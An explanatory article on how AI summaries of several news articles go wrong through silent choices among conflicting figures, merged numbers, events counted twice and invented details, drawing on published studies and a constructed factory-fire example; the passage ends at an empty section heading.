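# Duplicated events, invented details and merged figures in AI summaries of several news articles

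## How several articles become one summary, and the errors that result

A multi-document summary is a text that a program generates from several source documents. In news, these are usually articles from different outlets about the same event, summarized so that readers don't have to read them all. In 1998 Radev and McKeown, in *Generating Natural Language Summaries from Multiple On-Line Sources*, described SUMMONS, a system that took reports of terrorist attacks as filled-in templates (place, date, number of victims), compared them and wrote a short briefing. Large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing, now do this work, and ordinary products include the summaries. Kagi, a search company, uses AI to condense thousands of news feeds into one daily briefing with cited sources. Google's AI Overviews do something similar for web pages.

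Summarizing several articles is harder than summarizing one because the articles repeat one another, disagree on some facts, and each leave something out. A program that handles this badly can still produce a paragraph that reads well but contains a wrong number.

### Why honest reports give different figures

Take a constructed example, a factory fire that never happened, with three articles about it:

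| Article | Published | Dead | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | morning | 12 | 40 |
| B | afternoon of the same day | 15 | 38 |
| C | next day, after a correction | 14 | 52 |

The three articles can differ without any reporter having been careless. Suppose that by the afternoon two of the injured had died in hospital and rescuers had found one more body, which raised the death toll from 12 to 15 and reduced the number of injured from 40 to 38. Overnight the coroner discovered that officials had counted one victim twice, so the toll fell to 14. The hospital also began to include people whom paramedics had treated for smoke at the factory gate, so "injured" covers a broader group in C than in B, and the number rose to 52.

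Articles about a real disaster can disagree on the death toll even when they are published minutes apart. In *Detecting Discrepancies and Improving Intelligibility*, White, Cardie and colleagues studied 132 articles from five news organisations about the earthquake that struck Central America on 13 January 2001. CNN's second article reported at least two dead. Four minutes earlier, the Associated Press had reported at least twelve, and CNN had reported more than ten in the previous hour. The latest BBC and Reuters stories gave seven and five. On the second day, an AP article gave both its own toll of at least 122 and a police agency's figure of 234. Reading only the newest article would not reliably have given the current toll, because 22 of 107 articles over the first four days failed to give a complete and accurate picture of the toll as known at that moment, half of them because they left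 out the overall toll.

White and colleagues concluded that before treating two figures as conflicting, one has to check whether they are comparable. Both must concern the same earthquake, not an earlier one in the same place, and cover the same area and events, since one figure may cover the whole disaster and the other only one town or a landslide that followed. It also matters whether each number is confirmed or projected, and who gave it. In several cases, their own program, RIPTIDES, correctly found AP's latest toll but then replaced it with the toll of the 1986 El Salvador earthquake, which appeared in the same article.

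Combining articles from different countries adds further causes of error. For *GLOBESUMM*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2024) collected news in 26 languages. They found a Korean report that put a German government grant to a sea-rescue charity at about 1.14 billion won, while a Hungarian report gave the same amount as 790,000 euros. Other differences are mistakes in the articles themselves. A French article rated Hurricane Otis 5 on the Richter scale, which measures earthquakes, when it was a category 5 hurricane.

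Radev and McKeown reasoned that if a news agency lowers its own death toll, its first report was wrong, and if it raises the toll, the first report was incomplete or more people have died. This inference fails when the second number comes from a different agency, because a later report is not necessarily a better one. Their system, SUMMONS, therefore included both numbers and named the agency that reported each. For example, one of its summaries of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing attributed a count of at least six dead to Reuters and exactly five to the Associated Press.

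### From articles to finished text

A typical system finds articles, groups those about the same event, removes near-copies, puts the rest in order, writes the text and attaches citations. Each step can introduce its own kind of error.

To find articles, Ye and colleagues took event descriptions from Wikipedia's current-events page, translated them and ran a keyword search over the news in each language. People then checked the results by hand, because an article can be highly relevant to a description and still be about a different event. Checking by hand is hardly practical for a product that processes thousands of feeds a day. Such a product can therefore miss an article (without C, nothing corrects the 15) or include one about another event, such as a feature about a fire at the same factory ten years ago.

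Grouping articles requires a rule for deciding which ones cover the same event. *Comparative Personalization for Multi-document Summarization* (2025) gives an unusually explicit one. It links two news articles if they appeared no more than two days apart, share at least one named entity (a person, place or organisation) in the title or first three sentences, and score above 0.30 on a measure of shared vocabulary. Every article in a group must match every other, so a group that contains the first report cannot include a correction published three days later. The same procedure cuts articles to 300 words, which removes any revised toll that appears after that point.

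*NTS-CoT* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model compare article summaries two at a time to decide which describe the same event. If the model wrongly separates two articles about the same fire, one fire is counted as two. If it groups them with an article about a fire ten years ago, the victims of both fires are counted together. The program then gives each group the date that occurs most often in it, which can be wrong if many outlets copied an early error.

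Outlets often run copies of the same story. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how agency staff edit a wire story, local bureaus may edit it again, and newspapers cut it to fit the page. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a detector over 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so lacked many of the matching copies. The detector splits each article into overlapping runs of five words and counts two articles as copies if at least 60% of the distinct runs in the pair appear in both. It caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had trimmed the way client newspapers do, but none of the stories that three language models had reworded. In a labelled sample of 150 pairs, 27 were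 false matches, all caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages and paywall notices.

If a duplicate article is not filtered out, a model can mistake it for independent confirmation. When Metales and colleagues gave language models false claims about invented people, phi4, a fairly small model, accepted 21% of them after one report and 90% after three identical reprints. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, which was not a significant rise, and accepted none once a note stated that the reprints were a single source. The models were judging claims rather than writing summaries, so applying these results to summaries is an inference, though a small one.

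Removing copies can also remove new information. An agency's afternoon update may differ from its morning story by a single number, such as the death toll. Changing one word alters at most five of the several hundred five-word sequences in the article, so a detector that compares these sequences will treat the update as a copy. If the program then keeps the earlier version, it discards the new toll.

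The order in which the model receives the remaining articles may also matter. Ye and colleagues' program summarises the two oldest articles, combines the result with the third oldest, and continues in date order to the end. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three articles about abortion (one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral, one against) in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. Position explained roughly 4 to 7% of the variation in similarity but had no significant effect on an automatic score for factual consistency, so the finding concerns emphasis more than error. The finding may not generalise, since *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports no consistent position effect when GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3 model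 summarised 500 to 1,000 public comments. Neither experiment examined which of several casualty figures a model picks.

Ignoring time altogether is riskier. In *Narrative Consolidation*, Finger, Cortes and colleagues (2025) merged the four Gospels with a method that chose sentences by their similarity to the rest of the text. The merged version placed the preparations for the entry into Jerusalem after the arrest of Jesus. The same error in a news summary would put a correction before the report it corrects.

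A system can write the summary in one pass or several. Lyu and colleagues summarise each article separately, then combine the summaries in batches, because a single event can have more than a hundred articles. In a preliminary test, volunteers found unfaithful content in 28.6% of 1,500 single-article summaries and missing information in 23.7% of 300 combined summaries. Their system runs on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and current models probably do better. But the method carries a risk with any model, because the second round treats any errors from the first as source text.

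Most systems write a sentence first and then search for a passage to support it. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) reverses this order. Its program, CAMS, first breaks every article into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a reader can check separately ("15 people died"), and ties each to an exact quotation. It groups claims that mean the same thing before writing the summary. According to Guan, the program may still misread a passage, fill in the wrong name or date when it takes a claim out of its paragraph, match a quotation to the wrong place, merge two claims that are not equivalent, or approve a sentence that the passage does not support.

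Figures are most likely to go wrong at the merging step. Software that groups statements by similarity of meaning puts "30 killed" and "47 killed" together because they are nearly identical. CAMS also tests whether each claim implies the other, and without that test the precision of its groups drops from 90% to 71%. *LOOMSUM* (2026), a system for long documents that mix text and tables, similarly instructs its model to merge claims only if they agree on details such as the entity, the quantity measured and the reporting period, and to keep conflicting values separate.

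### The errors by name

A *repeated point* is one fact that a summary states twice, usually in different words. A *duplicated event* is one event, reported differently in two articles, that the summary presents as two. An *invented detail* is a name, number, cause or other particular that none of the articles contains. A *silent choice* gives one of several conflicting figures without a word about the others, and a *merged figure* is a number, or a set of numbers, that the program makes out of conflicting reports and presents as one undisputed account. The three articles about the constructed fire could yield all of them:

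| Sentence in the summary | Error | What the articles contain |
|---|---|---|
| "15 died." | silent choice | 15 in B, but 12 in A and 14 in C |
| "The fire left 15 dead and 52 injured." | merged figure, by recombination | 15 in B and 52 in C, together in none |
| "27 died." | merged figure, by addition | 12 in A and 15 in B |
| "Two fires killed 12 and 15 people." | duplicated event | one fire |
| "Fifteen people died. The blaze claimed 15 lives." | repeated point | one toll, in B |
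| "An electrical fault started the fire." | invented detail | no cause |

An ordinary model seems to make the silent choice by default. On 245 news stories with known disagreements, Guan found that a model without special machinery gave both sides, and credited each to an article that contained it, for only 18% of the conflicts. Typically it gave one value. A silent choice can be harmless, as "14 died" would be if C's correction is right, and the written rules that Ye and colleagues gave their model even call for dropping an outdated figure without mentioning it.

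When three articles each give a different death toll and injury count, a summary can recombine the figures into nine pairs, only three of which appear in any article. If the articles also differed on the number missing, there would be 27 combinations, still with only three that have a source. Adding 12 and 15 is a different error. The sum would be correct if A covered one building and B another, but here the program has treated two reports of one fire as reports of two fires, which is also why the summary says "two fires". People who count events from news reports have to guard against the same mistake. The procedure in *Counting Protests in News Articles* (2021) puts syndicated copies and similar stories next to each other so that reviewers can recognise repeat coverage of one protest.

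Most people use "hallucination" in the narrow sense of invented details, meaning content that the sources do not support. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) also count redundant and off-topic points as hallucinations, so their rates are not directly comparable with narrower counts. They observe that fabrications are hard to identify because many are only slight changes in wording.

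A summary is faithful if its sources support it, and true if it matches what happened. "15 died" is faithful to B but false if the correction is right. The sentence about the electrical fault would be unfaithful even if the fault turned out to be the real cause, because the model did not get it from the articles. The choice of standard can change how a summary is rated. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when checked only against the source, but recovered when outside knowledge also counted. The researchers' explanation is that human writers more often add background on purpose, which a source-only check marks as hallucination. A citation helps only with faithfulness, because the passage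 it leads to may be wrong.

Errors vary just as much in how easily a reader could notice them. A reader can spot a repeated point from the summary alone, since both statements appear there. "Two fires" may puzzle anyone who has followed the news that day. "15 dead and 52 injured" looks ordinary, and a reader who looks up either number will find it in a real article. The error usually shows only when someone compares B and C and sees that neither article reports the two numbers together.

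## Repeated and invented points: a controlled test on overlapping news articles

To count the invented and repeated points in a summary, researchers need to know which facts each source article contains, and few collections of real news come with such a list. Belem and colleagues avoided this problem by testing models on synthetic articles, which GPT-4o had written from lists of facts. They ran the experiments between July and October 2024 and published the final version in April 2025 in the proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Newer models have since replaced all five they tested, so the error rates are only of historical interest. The breakdown of errors is still informative, because very little of what the study counts as hallucination was invented.

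### Articles written from known facts

The articles come from *Summary of a Haystack* (2024), a test of how models handle long inputs. GPT-4o proposed subtopics for five news topics, with at least three facts for each subtopic. For each article, it was then given randomly chosen facts and wrote about 750 words that included all of them. Each topic has 100 articles, and each fact appears in at least five of them. The topics are mostly business news, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and the strategy of Foot Locker, a shoe retailer. One fact in the Foot Locker articles is that the company had sales of $2.33 billion in the fourth quarter of 2022, above the $2.15 billion analysts had expected.

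Belem and colleagues grouped the articles into sets of two, three, four, five and ten on the same topic, with 500 sets of each size. In every set, at least two facts about a chosen subtopic appeared in more than one article. On average, a pair of articles contained 5.2 facts about the subtopic, and a set of ten contained 9.2.

The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B. Each had to list everything the articles reported about the subtopic in one-sentence bullet points, or write "No insights found" if there was nothing. In a second version of the task, the models had to list only facts that at least two articles mentioned.

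The instructions asked for a concise summary but set no word limit. In an earlier trial with a 300-word limit, most models wrote far more than the relevant facts needed, apparently to fill the space. Without the limit, their summaries were 50 to 150 words shorter. A news product that asks for a fixed length may also get padded summaries.

### How the scoring works

For each set, the known facts about the subtopic serve as an answer key. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, compared the key with the bullets in both directions. It decided whether any bullet covered each fact in the key fully, partly or not at all, then whether any fact in the key covered each bullet, and the lower of the two labels counted. From these labels Belem and colleagues calculated two averages over all S summaries:

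recall = (1/S) × Σ (facts in the key that the summary covers ÷ all facts in the key)

hallucination rate = (1/S) × Σ (bullets that match no fact in the key ÷ all bullets)

Suppose the key has five facts about Foot Locker's sales and a model writes seven bullets, four of which match. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and the hallucination rate is 3/7, or 43%. The three unmatched bullets might be an invented sales figure, a repeat of an earlier bullet, and a closing remark that the company faces a changing market, but each raises the rate by the same amount. Because the scoring pairs facts and bullets one to one, a model that covered all five facts in seven bullets would still have a rate of 2/7, or 29%. When summarising two articles, most of the models wrote more bullets than the key had facts.

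A partial match counted as a match. That could be too lenient with numbers, because a bullet with the right company and quarter but the wrong sales figure might count as a partial match. But in the news summaries, a stricter reading changed the results by less than 5%. The choice of grader probably mattered little too. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini picked the same bullet for a fact in about 95% of cases, and in 91% of those they agreed on how well it covered the fact.

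### Rates on news articles

On the news sets, an average of 20 to 45% of a summary's bullets matched nothing in the key, depending on the model and the number of articles. The figure of up to 75% in the paper's abstract comes from a parallel test on conversations, such as a doctor's appointment or a study group, where the rates ranged from 52 to 75%. Belem and colleagues suspect that news is easier because its facts usually involve a well-known company, a number or a date. The scoring is also less reliable for conversations, where the treatment of partial matches could shift the results by up to 30 points.

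Adding articles mainly increased omissions. As the sets grew from two articles to ten, recall generally fell. The hallucination rate changed by at most about 5 percentage points for four of the models and rose by up to 10 for Gemini.

When the models had to list only facts that at least two articles mentioned, their summaries became shorter, but the hallucination rate rose by 10.5 points on average. Hardly any of these errors were inventions. In a manual check, 59 to 67% of the errors were facts that only one article reported. The summaries reported these facts faithfully, but a reader who had asked for corroborated facts would have wrongly believed that at least two articles mentioned them.

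One part of the study tested for something close to the invented cause in the factory-fire example. Belem and colleagues took 250 sets and asked the models about a subtopic that suited the theme but wasn't discussed in any of the articles. The correct answer was "No insights found". Llama 3.1 gave it most reliably, in 71% of the news cases, and wrote a summary in the other 29%. GPT-4o wrote a summary about 44% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so about 79% of the time on conversations. The models refused less often when they were given more articles. The test counted a response as a failure whether the model listed real facts from a neighbouring subtopic or made something up, and it did not separate the two.

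For all five models, bullets near the end of a summary were less accurate than earlier ones. The first three positions were an exception, because summaries often opened with a general remark that matched no fact. GPT-4o and Gemini also tended to end with one or two "takeaways", so part of the decline comes from harmless filler.

Part of the decline may be more serious. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in summaries of single long documents, scoring how well the source supported each claim from 0 to 1. For documents of about 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words), the first fifth of Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries scored 0.76 and the last fifth scored 0.61. Not all summaries get worse at the end. Scores for human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered, and Mistral 7B showed no steady decline either.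 When generating the last sentence, Llama's attention was more focused on its own earlier text than Mistral's was, but this is only a correlation from two small models.

Dividing the document, summarising each part and merging the results flattened the curve more than any other remedy, raising the score for the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75. Lyu and colleagues' news system works in much the same way.

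Belem and colleagues also traced some of the unmatched bullets to individual articles by looking for 50-character strings that appeared in both. With ten input articles, slightly more of these bullets came from the last articles than from the first for three of the five models. In Ma's later experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the first article, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the task. A bullet that copies 50 characters from an article is unlikely to be invented, even though it counts towards the hallucination rate.

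### What the errors were

To see what was wrong with the unmatched bullets, two of the researchers compared more than 700 bullets with the source articles. They looked only at pairs of articles, because longer sets would have taken too much reading. They sorted the errors into four types, and one bullet could belong to several, so the shares for a single model can add up to more than 100%. Two colleagues also labelled a sample, and at least three of the four people chose the same type for 81% of the bullets.

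The table gives the lowest and highest share among the five models, for news summaries only:

| Type of error | What it covers | Share of errors, all facts on the subtopic | Share of errors, shared facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedantic | correct but empty or needlessly detailed: opening remarks, takeaways, paraphrases of the subtopic | 52–79% | 16–53% |
| Instruction inconsistency | off-topic, redundant or, where the task required it, not shared by two articles | 23–87% | 71–86% |
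| Context inconsistency | a detail from an article, oversimplified or exaggerated | 11–36% | 9–17% |
| Fabrication | contradicted or unsupported by the articles | 0–9% | 0–2% |

An editor would cut most of these bullets rather than correct them. Based on the published percentages, about nine of the 443 errors are fabrications, four of them by Gemini 1.5 Flash. If 2% of the errors are fabrications and errors make up 20 to 45% of the bullets, fewer than one bullet in a hundred is a fabrication. With the worst figures, 9% and 45%, the share is about 4%. These estimates rest on small samples and may be too low, since fabrications are easy to miss.

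Distortions were several times as common. Examples of context inconsistencies are a bullet that presents one person's opinion as a general claim and one that names only a specific bank where the article referred to banks and government agencies. Such sentences are also hallucinations in the narrow sense because the articles do not support them as written, although each is based on something real.

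### Why removing repeated points helped so little

Belem and colleagues give no separate rate for repeated points. They group these with off-topic facts under "instruction inconsistency" and report only that GPT-4o and Qwen 2 often produced both. An attempt to delete repeated points automatically offers some indirect evidence.

GPT-4o mini compared every pair of bullets in a summary, and the program dropped one bullet from each pair the model judged redundant. This lowered the hallucination rate on the news summaries by only 0.1 to 0.7 points, depending on which model wrote them. A specialised classifier, which tests whether two sentences imply each other, lowered the rate by 0.2 to 1.3 points but also lowered recall by 1.9 to 4.1 points. Deleting a true repeat should not change recall, because the remaining bullet still covers the fact, so the classifier must have removed bullets that contained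 new information.

The small effect could mean that repeats were rare, but Belem and colleagues suspect that the software failed to find them. They also point out that many bullets mix a repeated fact with a new one, so keeping the whole bullet leaves the repetition in and deleting it loses the new fact. They suggest splitting bullets into smaller claims before deciding what to delete.

A filter for off-topic bullets did no better. In its strict setting, it lowered GPT-4o's hallucination rate by 1.9 points and its recall by 8.6. Keeping only the first five bullets, the crudest method, worked best, lowering GPT-4o's hallucination rate by 6.1 points and its recall by 4.7. One would expect this if models write too many bullets and the later ones are worse.

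### No contradictions in the articles

The main limit of the experiment is that the synthetic articles do not contradict one another, so the experiment does not test whether summaries choose between conflicting claims without saying so, or merge conflicting figures. Testing for those errors requires contradictory articles, and testing for duplicated events requires articles that report the same event differently.

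GPT-4o mini also marked some correct bullets as hallucinated because it compared them only with the answer key, not with the articles. According to Belem and colleagues, this happened mostly when a model had merged two general ideas into one sentence. Overlapping facts in the key could lower a model's recall. Several facts in the Foot Locker list concern the plan to sell more brands other than Nike, and a model that sensibly covered such facts in one bullet got credit for only one of them.

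GPT-4o wrote the articles and some of the summaries, and its smaller version graded all the summaries. This could favour GPT-4o's way of wording things.

### Reporters' questions about real documents

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, used real documents and reached a similar view of the errors. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. In July and August 2025 they put five questions to ChatGPT (then running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to specific testimony with page numbers. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except in ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. This produced 40 answers.

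Twelve of the 40 answers, or 30%, contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. These figures can't be compared with the 20 to 45% in the synthetic test, because here one bad sentence was enough to count the whole answer as hallucinated, while Belem and colleagues counted individual bullets. Faulty answers usually had more than one error, with an average of four for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. When asked for the similarities and differences between a court ruling and a *Washington Post* article, ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated no matter how many other documents they had.

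The tools mostly added interpretation that the documents did not support, rather than getting names or numbers wrong. For example, they described an article as written for a general audience when nothing in it indicated that. They also dropped attributions, so a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. The same error occurred in the synthetic test, where an opinion became a general claim. Hagar and colleagues conclude that the models "don't invent facts", which is slightly overstated, since they also found several fabricated quotations. ChatGPT also presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that the source it cited did not contain.

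Losing attribution probably also matters when sources give conflicting figures, although the study did not examine such cases. If a summary changes "Reuters reports 15 dead" to "15 died", the reader has no reason to suspect that another agency reported a different number.

The sample is small. NotebookLM's 13% is two answers out of 15, and one more faulty answer would have raised it to 20%. One researcher marked all the answers, and the documents covered one topic. Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's better result to its citations, but they acknowledge that the tools differ in several ways and that the error rates are only indicative.

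### Results for models from 2026

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence on how newer models summarize sets of news articles. One of their five datasets contains 245 sets of English news articles, with each set covering a single event. They told the models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, not to add information that the articles did not contain. For 200 of the sets, three crowd workers each compared six summaries, five by the models and one by a human, and rated them from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

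On a subset of 24 sets, the human summaries scored 0.32 points higher for faithfulness than the average of the five models, and 0.38 points higher for informativeness. The models might have seen the human summaries in training, so Liu and colleagues paid people to write new ones without AI. With the new summaries, the gap in faithfulness widened to 0.38 points. The models scored slightly higher only on coherence, meaning how well the parts of the text fit together.

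Of the four ratings, conciseness is the closest measure of repetition, and the original human summaries led on it by only 0.07 points. That would fit with newer models repeating themselves little more than human writers do, but raters may also have marked summaries down for wordiness.

Asking a model to check its own work helped only slightly. Across all five datasets, the human summary won 68% of the faithfulness comparisons when the models wrote in a single pass, and 64% after each model had reread the source, looked for factual errors and omissions in its draft, and revised it.

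These ratings do not show what share of sentences are invented or repeated. For simpler summarization tasks, the software company Vectara runs a leaderboard showing the percentage of summaries in which models hallucinate. It uses texts from a non-public collection, and its newer version covers models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But SourcePulse's short profile *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara* lists multi-document summarization as a planned addition, so the leaderboard's rates do not carry over to summaries of several articles.

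Liu and colleagues say the errors that remain in model summaries are often subtle, such as a changed quantity, a reversed cause or events in the wrong order, and are hard to detect reliably. They do not report how often each kind occurred.

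## One event told as two: extracting attacks from Colombian newspapers

To avoid presenting one event as two, a program has to decide whether two reports describe the same event, a task researchers call event coreference resolution. *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides each mention of an event into a trigger, the word that signals it ("shot", "convicted"), and arguments, such as the participants, time and place. In one of the paper's examples, two articles about the killing of Jerry Ortiz, a sheriff's deputy in Los Angeles County, report different events. One reports that a parolee was found in a bathtub near the scene, and the other that a jury convicted a gang member of the murder.

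### Why systems split or fuse events

The strictest rule is to treat two mentions as the same event only if all their arguments match. *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets* (Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECB+, the collection of news articles on which researchers have developed most systems, follows this rule. But articles often describe the same place or time in different ways. One report on the factory fire might name the town and give the date of the fire, while another names the district and gives the date on which the last victim died. A program that compares such details too literally will find two fires, and a death toll that rises from 12 to 15 adds another mismatch. *The Course of News Events* (2026), which matches news coverage to entries in a disaster database, adds that typos and variant spellings of place names are frequent, and that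 articles don't always mention the exact place.

Looser rules cause the opposite error. That study matched events only by country and date, so it may have merged separate landslides that happened in one country at about the same time. Similar wording can also mislead a program. Yao and colleagues show that in the usual training data, mentions of the same event tend to have similar triggers and mentions of different events usually don't. Systems therefore learn to rely on the trigger and neglect the arguments, although two shootings in one week may differ only in the victim's name and the street.

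The method in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) fused two shootings in the United States with the George Floyd protests, which took place in the same period. It gave them the same "fingerprint" and then assigned thousands of articles about the protests to an attack.

Even a careful human reader would sometimes hesitate over whether two mentions refer to the same event. *Cross-document Event Identity via Dense Annotation* (2021) notes that the sentence around a mention often leaves out the arguments, such as participants or place, that would settle the question. It also takes up an older proposal, originally about people and things, that some pairs are neither the same nor different but nearly identical. An ambush and the day-long battle that grew out of it could be such a pair.

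### From newspaper scans to records

Anderson, Benítez and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets*, had to make these decisions for an archive of 235,000 scanned articles published in Colombian newspapers between 1992 and 2022. They wanted a dataset of violent events in Colombia's armed conflict, which the government had long failed to document systematically.

The extraction program filled in the same form for each article separately, while a summarizer writes one text from several articles, so the error rates here do not predict how often summaries go wrong. But both have to work out which details in an article belong to which event, and which articles describe the same event, so a summarizer can make the same kinds of mistakes.

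Software first turned the scans into text. GPT-4o mini then summarized each article and answered 32 questions about it, such as where the attack happened and how many victims there were. The model was more accurate on narrow questions, such as whether FARC, the country's largest guerrilla group, was involved, than on broader ones, such as who the attacker was.

GPT first judged whether each article was mainly about one specific incident, and those that were not were removed. It then read its own summaries and judged whether each concerned one event, one main event with others in passing, or several events equally. This step removed another 59,380 articles, because GPT had trouble separating the details when an article covered several attacks with different places, groups and victims. Anderson and colleagues assumed that the newspapers had also reported each of these attacks in a separate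 article. If an attack in a remote village appeared only in a weekly round-up, it is missing from the dataset.

A news summarizer can't easily do the same, because articles that cover several incidents may be the most important sources on the day of a disaster or a wave of attacks.

Anderson and colleagues describe the model as nearly perfect on single-event articles, a description that fits some questions better than others. They checked by hand a random sample of 514 articles that remained after filtering. The model identified the location correctly in 98.6% of them and the attacking group in about 96%. It was correct on the number of victims in 89.7%, the type of violence in 86.6% and the type of victim in 84.6%. The mistakes resembled the problem the filter was meant to remove. Wrong locations came from articles that mentioned several places, and wrong victim counts usually came from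 articles with several groups of victims. There is no comparable error rate for the articles the filter removed.

In one case, an article reported 14 people killed and 23 injured, and GPT recorded 14 victims. That number matches the article's death count, but if other records count the injured as victims too, a total across the records mixes two definitions of "victim".

Four of the 514 articles were unreadable after scanning, but the model answered the questions anyway, so its answers were invented in the strict sense. To address this, Anderson and colleagues excluded texts of fewer than 500 characters, where scanning had consistently failed.

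### Finding repeat coverage

Several newspapers often covered the same attack, sometimes over several days. To learn how to recognise articles about the same attack, the researchers labelled 2,245 articles from four three-month periods by hand. Of these, 1,511 described an event that no other article covered. The other 734 covered 189 events, an average of almost four articles each. The sample therefore contained 1,700 events, and counting each article as a separate attack would have overestimated the total by 32%.

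They then trained a classifier to compare pairs of articles. The similarity of the full texts mattered most to its decisions, followed by whether the first-named locations matched and the number of days between the articles. The number of victims was not among the 19 features, so a revised toll alone could not make the classifier count one attack as two.

On a test set with equal numbers of matching and non-matching article pairs, the classifier recognised 95% of the pairs that described the same event but also joined 28% of those that did not. The false-match rate matters far more in an archive, where almost all pairs are non-matching. The labelled sample had about 190 articles a month, which make nearly 18,000 pairs, so a false-match rate of 28% would produce about 5,000 wrong links each month.

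Two safeguards reduced this risk. The program accepted only matches scoring 0.95 or higher, and it required every article in a group to match every other, so a chain of similar articles could not link two unrelated attacks. It kept the article with the most information from each group, which was not necessarily the one with the latest toll.

This reduced 107,445 articles to 78,685 events, a cut of 27%. The paper gives the figure of 107,445 before it describes removing the multi-event articles, but the later figures fit only if that many articles remained after both filters. Anderson and colleagues chose the cutoff so that the share of duplicates would be close to the 24% in their hand-labelled sample, so the similarity of the two percentages doesn't independently confirm the total. At the sample's rate, about 81,400 events would have remained, roughly 2,700 more than the program found. The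 program may have merged too many attacks, or the rest of the archive may have contained more repeat coverage than the sample.

The overlap between the newspaper dataset and that of Colombia's Center for Historical Memory depended heavily on the matching rule. When all the parties involved had to match and the locations could be at most 20 km apart, 5.9% of the events in the newspaper dataset also appeared in the Center's data. When one common party and a distance of up to 40 km were enough, the share was 10.2%.

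One of the matches concerns a 17-year-old boy who died in San Pablo in 2011. The Center lists a bombing by the air force. The newspaper article names the air force and the police, and mentions a preliminary forensic report of four gunshot wounds. A program that required both records to give the same parties and cause of death would count him as two victims.

### What a wrong match does to a total

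In a hypothetical month, three attacks killed 4, 15 and 3 people. Two newspapers covered the largest attack, and the earlier article put the death toll at 12. The two smaller attacks happened in neighbouring villages in the same week.

| What the program does | Attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Matches every article correctly and uses the latest toll | 3 | 4 + 15 + 3 = 22 |
| Counts the largest attack twice | 4 | 4 + 12 + 15 + 3 = 34 |
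| Fuses the two village attacks and keeps one record | 2 | 4 + 15 = 19 |
| Makes both mistakes | 3 | 4 + 12 + 15 = 31 |

When the program makes both mistakes, the number of attacks is correct again, but the death toll is too high by nine. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the matching worked. The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because the program has the most chances to duplicate the attacks with the most coverage, which often have the highest death tolls.

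Using a single news source reduces duplication but does not prevent it. *Jawboning the Fed* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, 2026) used only Reuters articles to count how often politicians publicly pressured the US central bank. Three language models compared pairs of articles and decided by majority vote whether both covered the same event. The first step alone reduced 11,696 articles to 7,707 events. People later checked 250 classified events, but only for whether the politician wanted lower or higher interest rates, so the check would not reveal an event listed twice.

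Ready-made databases can contain duplicates by design. GDELT, which indexes news from around the world, creates a separate row for each pair of actors and each type of event. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) warns that counting GDELT rows therefore greatly overstates the amount of coverage.

A wrong match can also change which events appear in a summary. The news timeline system of Lyu and colleagues uses the number of articles in a group as a sign of an event's importance. Splitting the coverage of one attack into two groups therefore makes the attack look less important than it was, while merging two events into one group makes the combined event look more important than either one.

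### Summary sentences traced to a different fire

Confusing two events can also result in a correct sentence with the wrong citation. B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Where did you get that?* for intelligence analysts, who cannot report anything without knowing its source. The work began at a 2023 workshop and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is weak evidence of how well current models write. For each summary sentence, a separate program chose the three source passages closest in meaning, and three annotators judged whether the passages supported or contradicted the sentence.

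Many of the contradictions were what the researchers call time shifts, where the passage described a different time, when the facts were different. In summaries of newswire articles, time shifts accounted for all five cases in which the passage contradicted what the sentence stated. In a collection of tweets, Reddit posts and news about disasters, they accounted for most of the six such cases. For one sentence in the disaster collection, the second of the three passages was about a different fire, but the annotators still marked the sentence as fully supported, so only that link was wrong. Some other sentences were too vague for the annotators to tell which fire or disaster they referred to.

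B and colleagues found few real errors in the newswire summaries. One summary described one of four alleged masterminds of a terrorist attack as "the" mastermind. The samples were small, with 30 sentences for each method on each collection, and the annotators disagreed widely. On the disaster material, one marked 11 contradictions, another marked 4 and the third marked none.

Such a link can mislead a reader checking a toll, because the passage about the other fire may contain a clear number. Software that checks summaries against passages chosen this way could make the same mistake and reject a correct figure.

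### How well newer models recognise the same event

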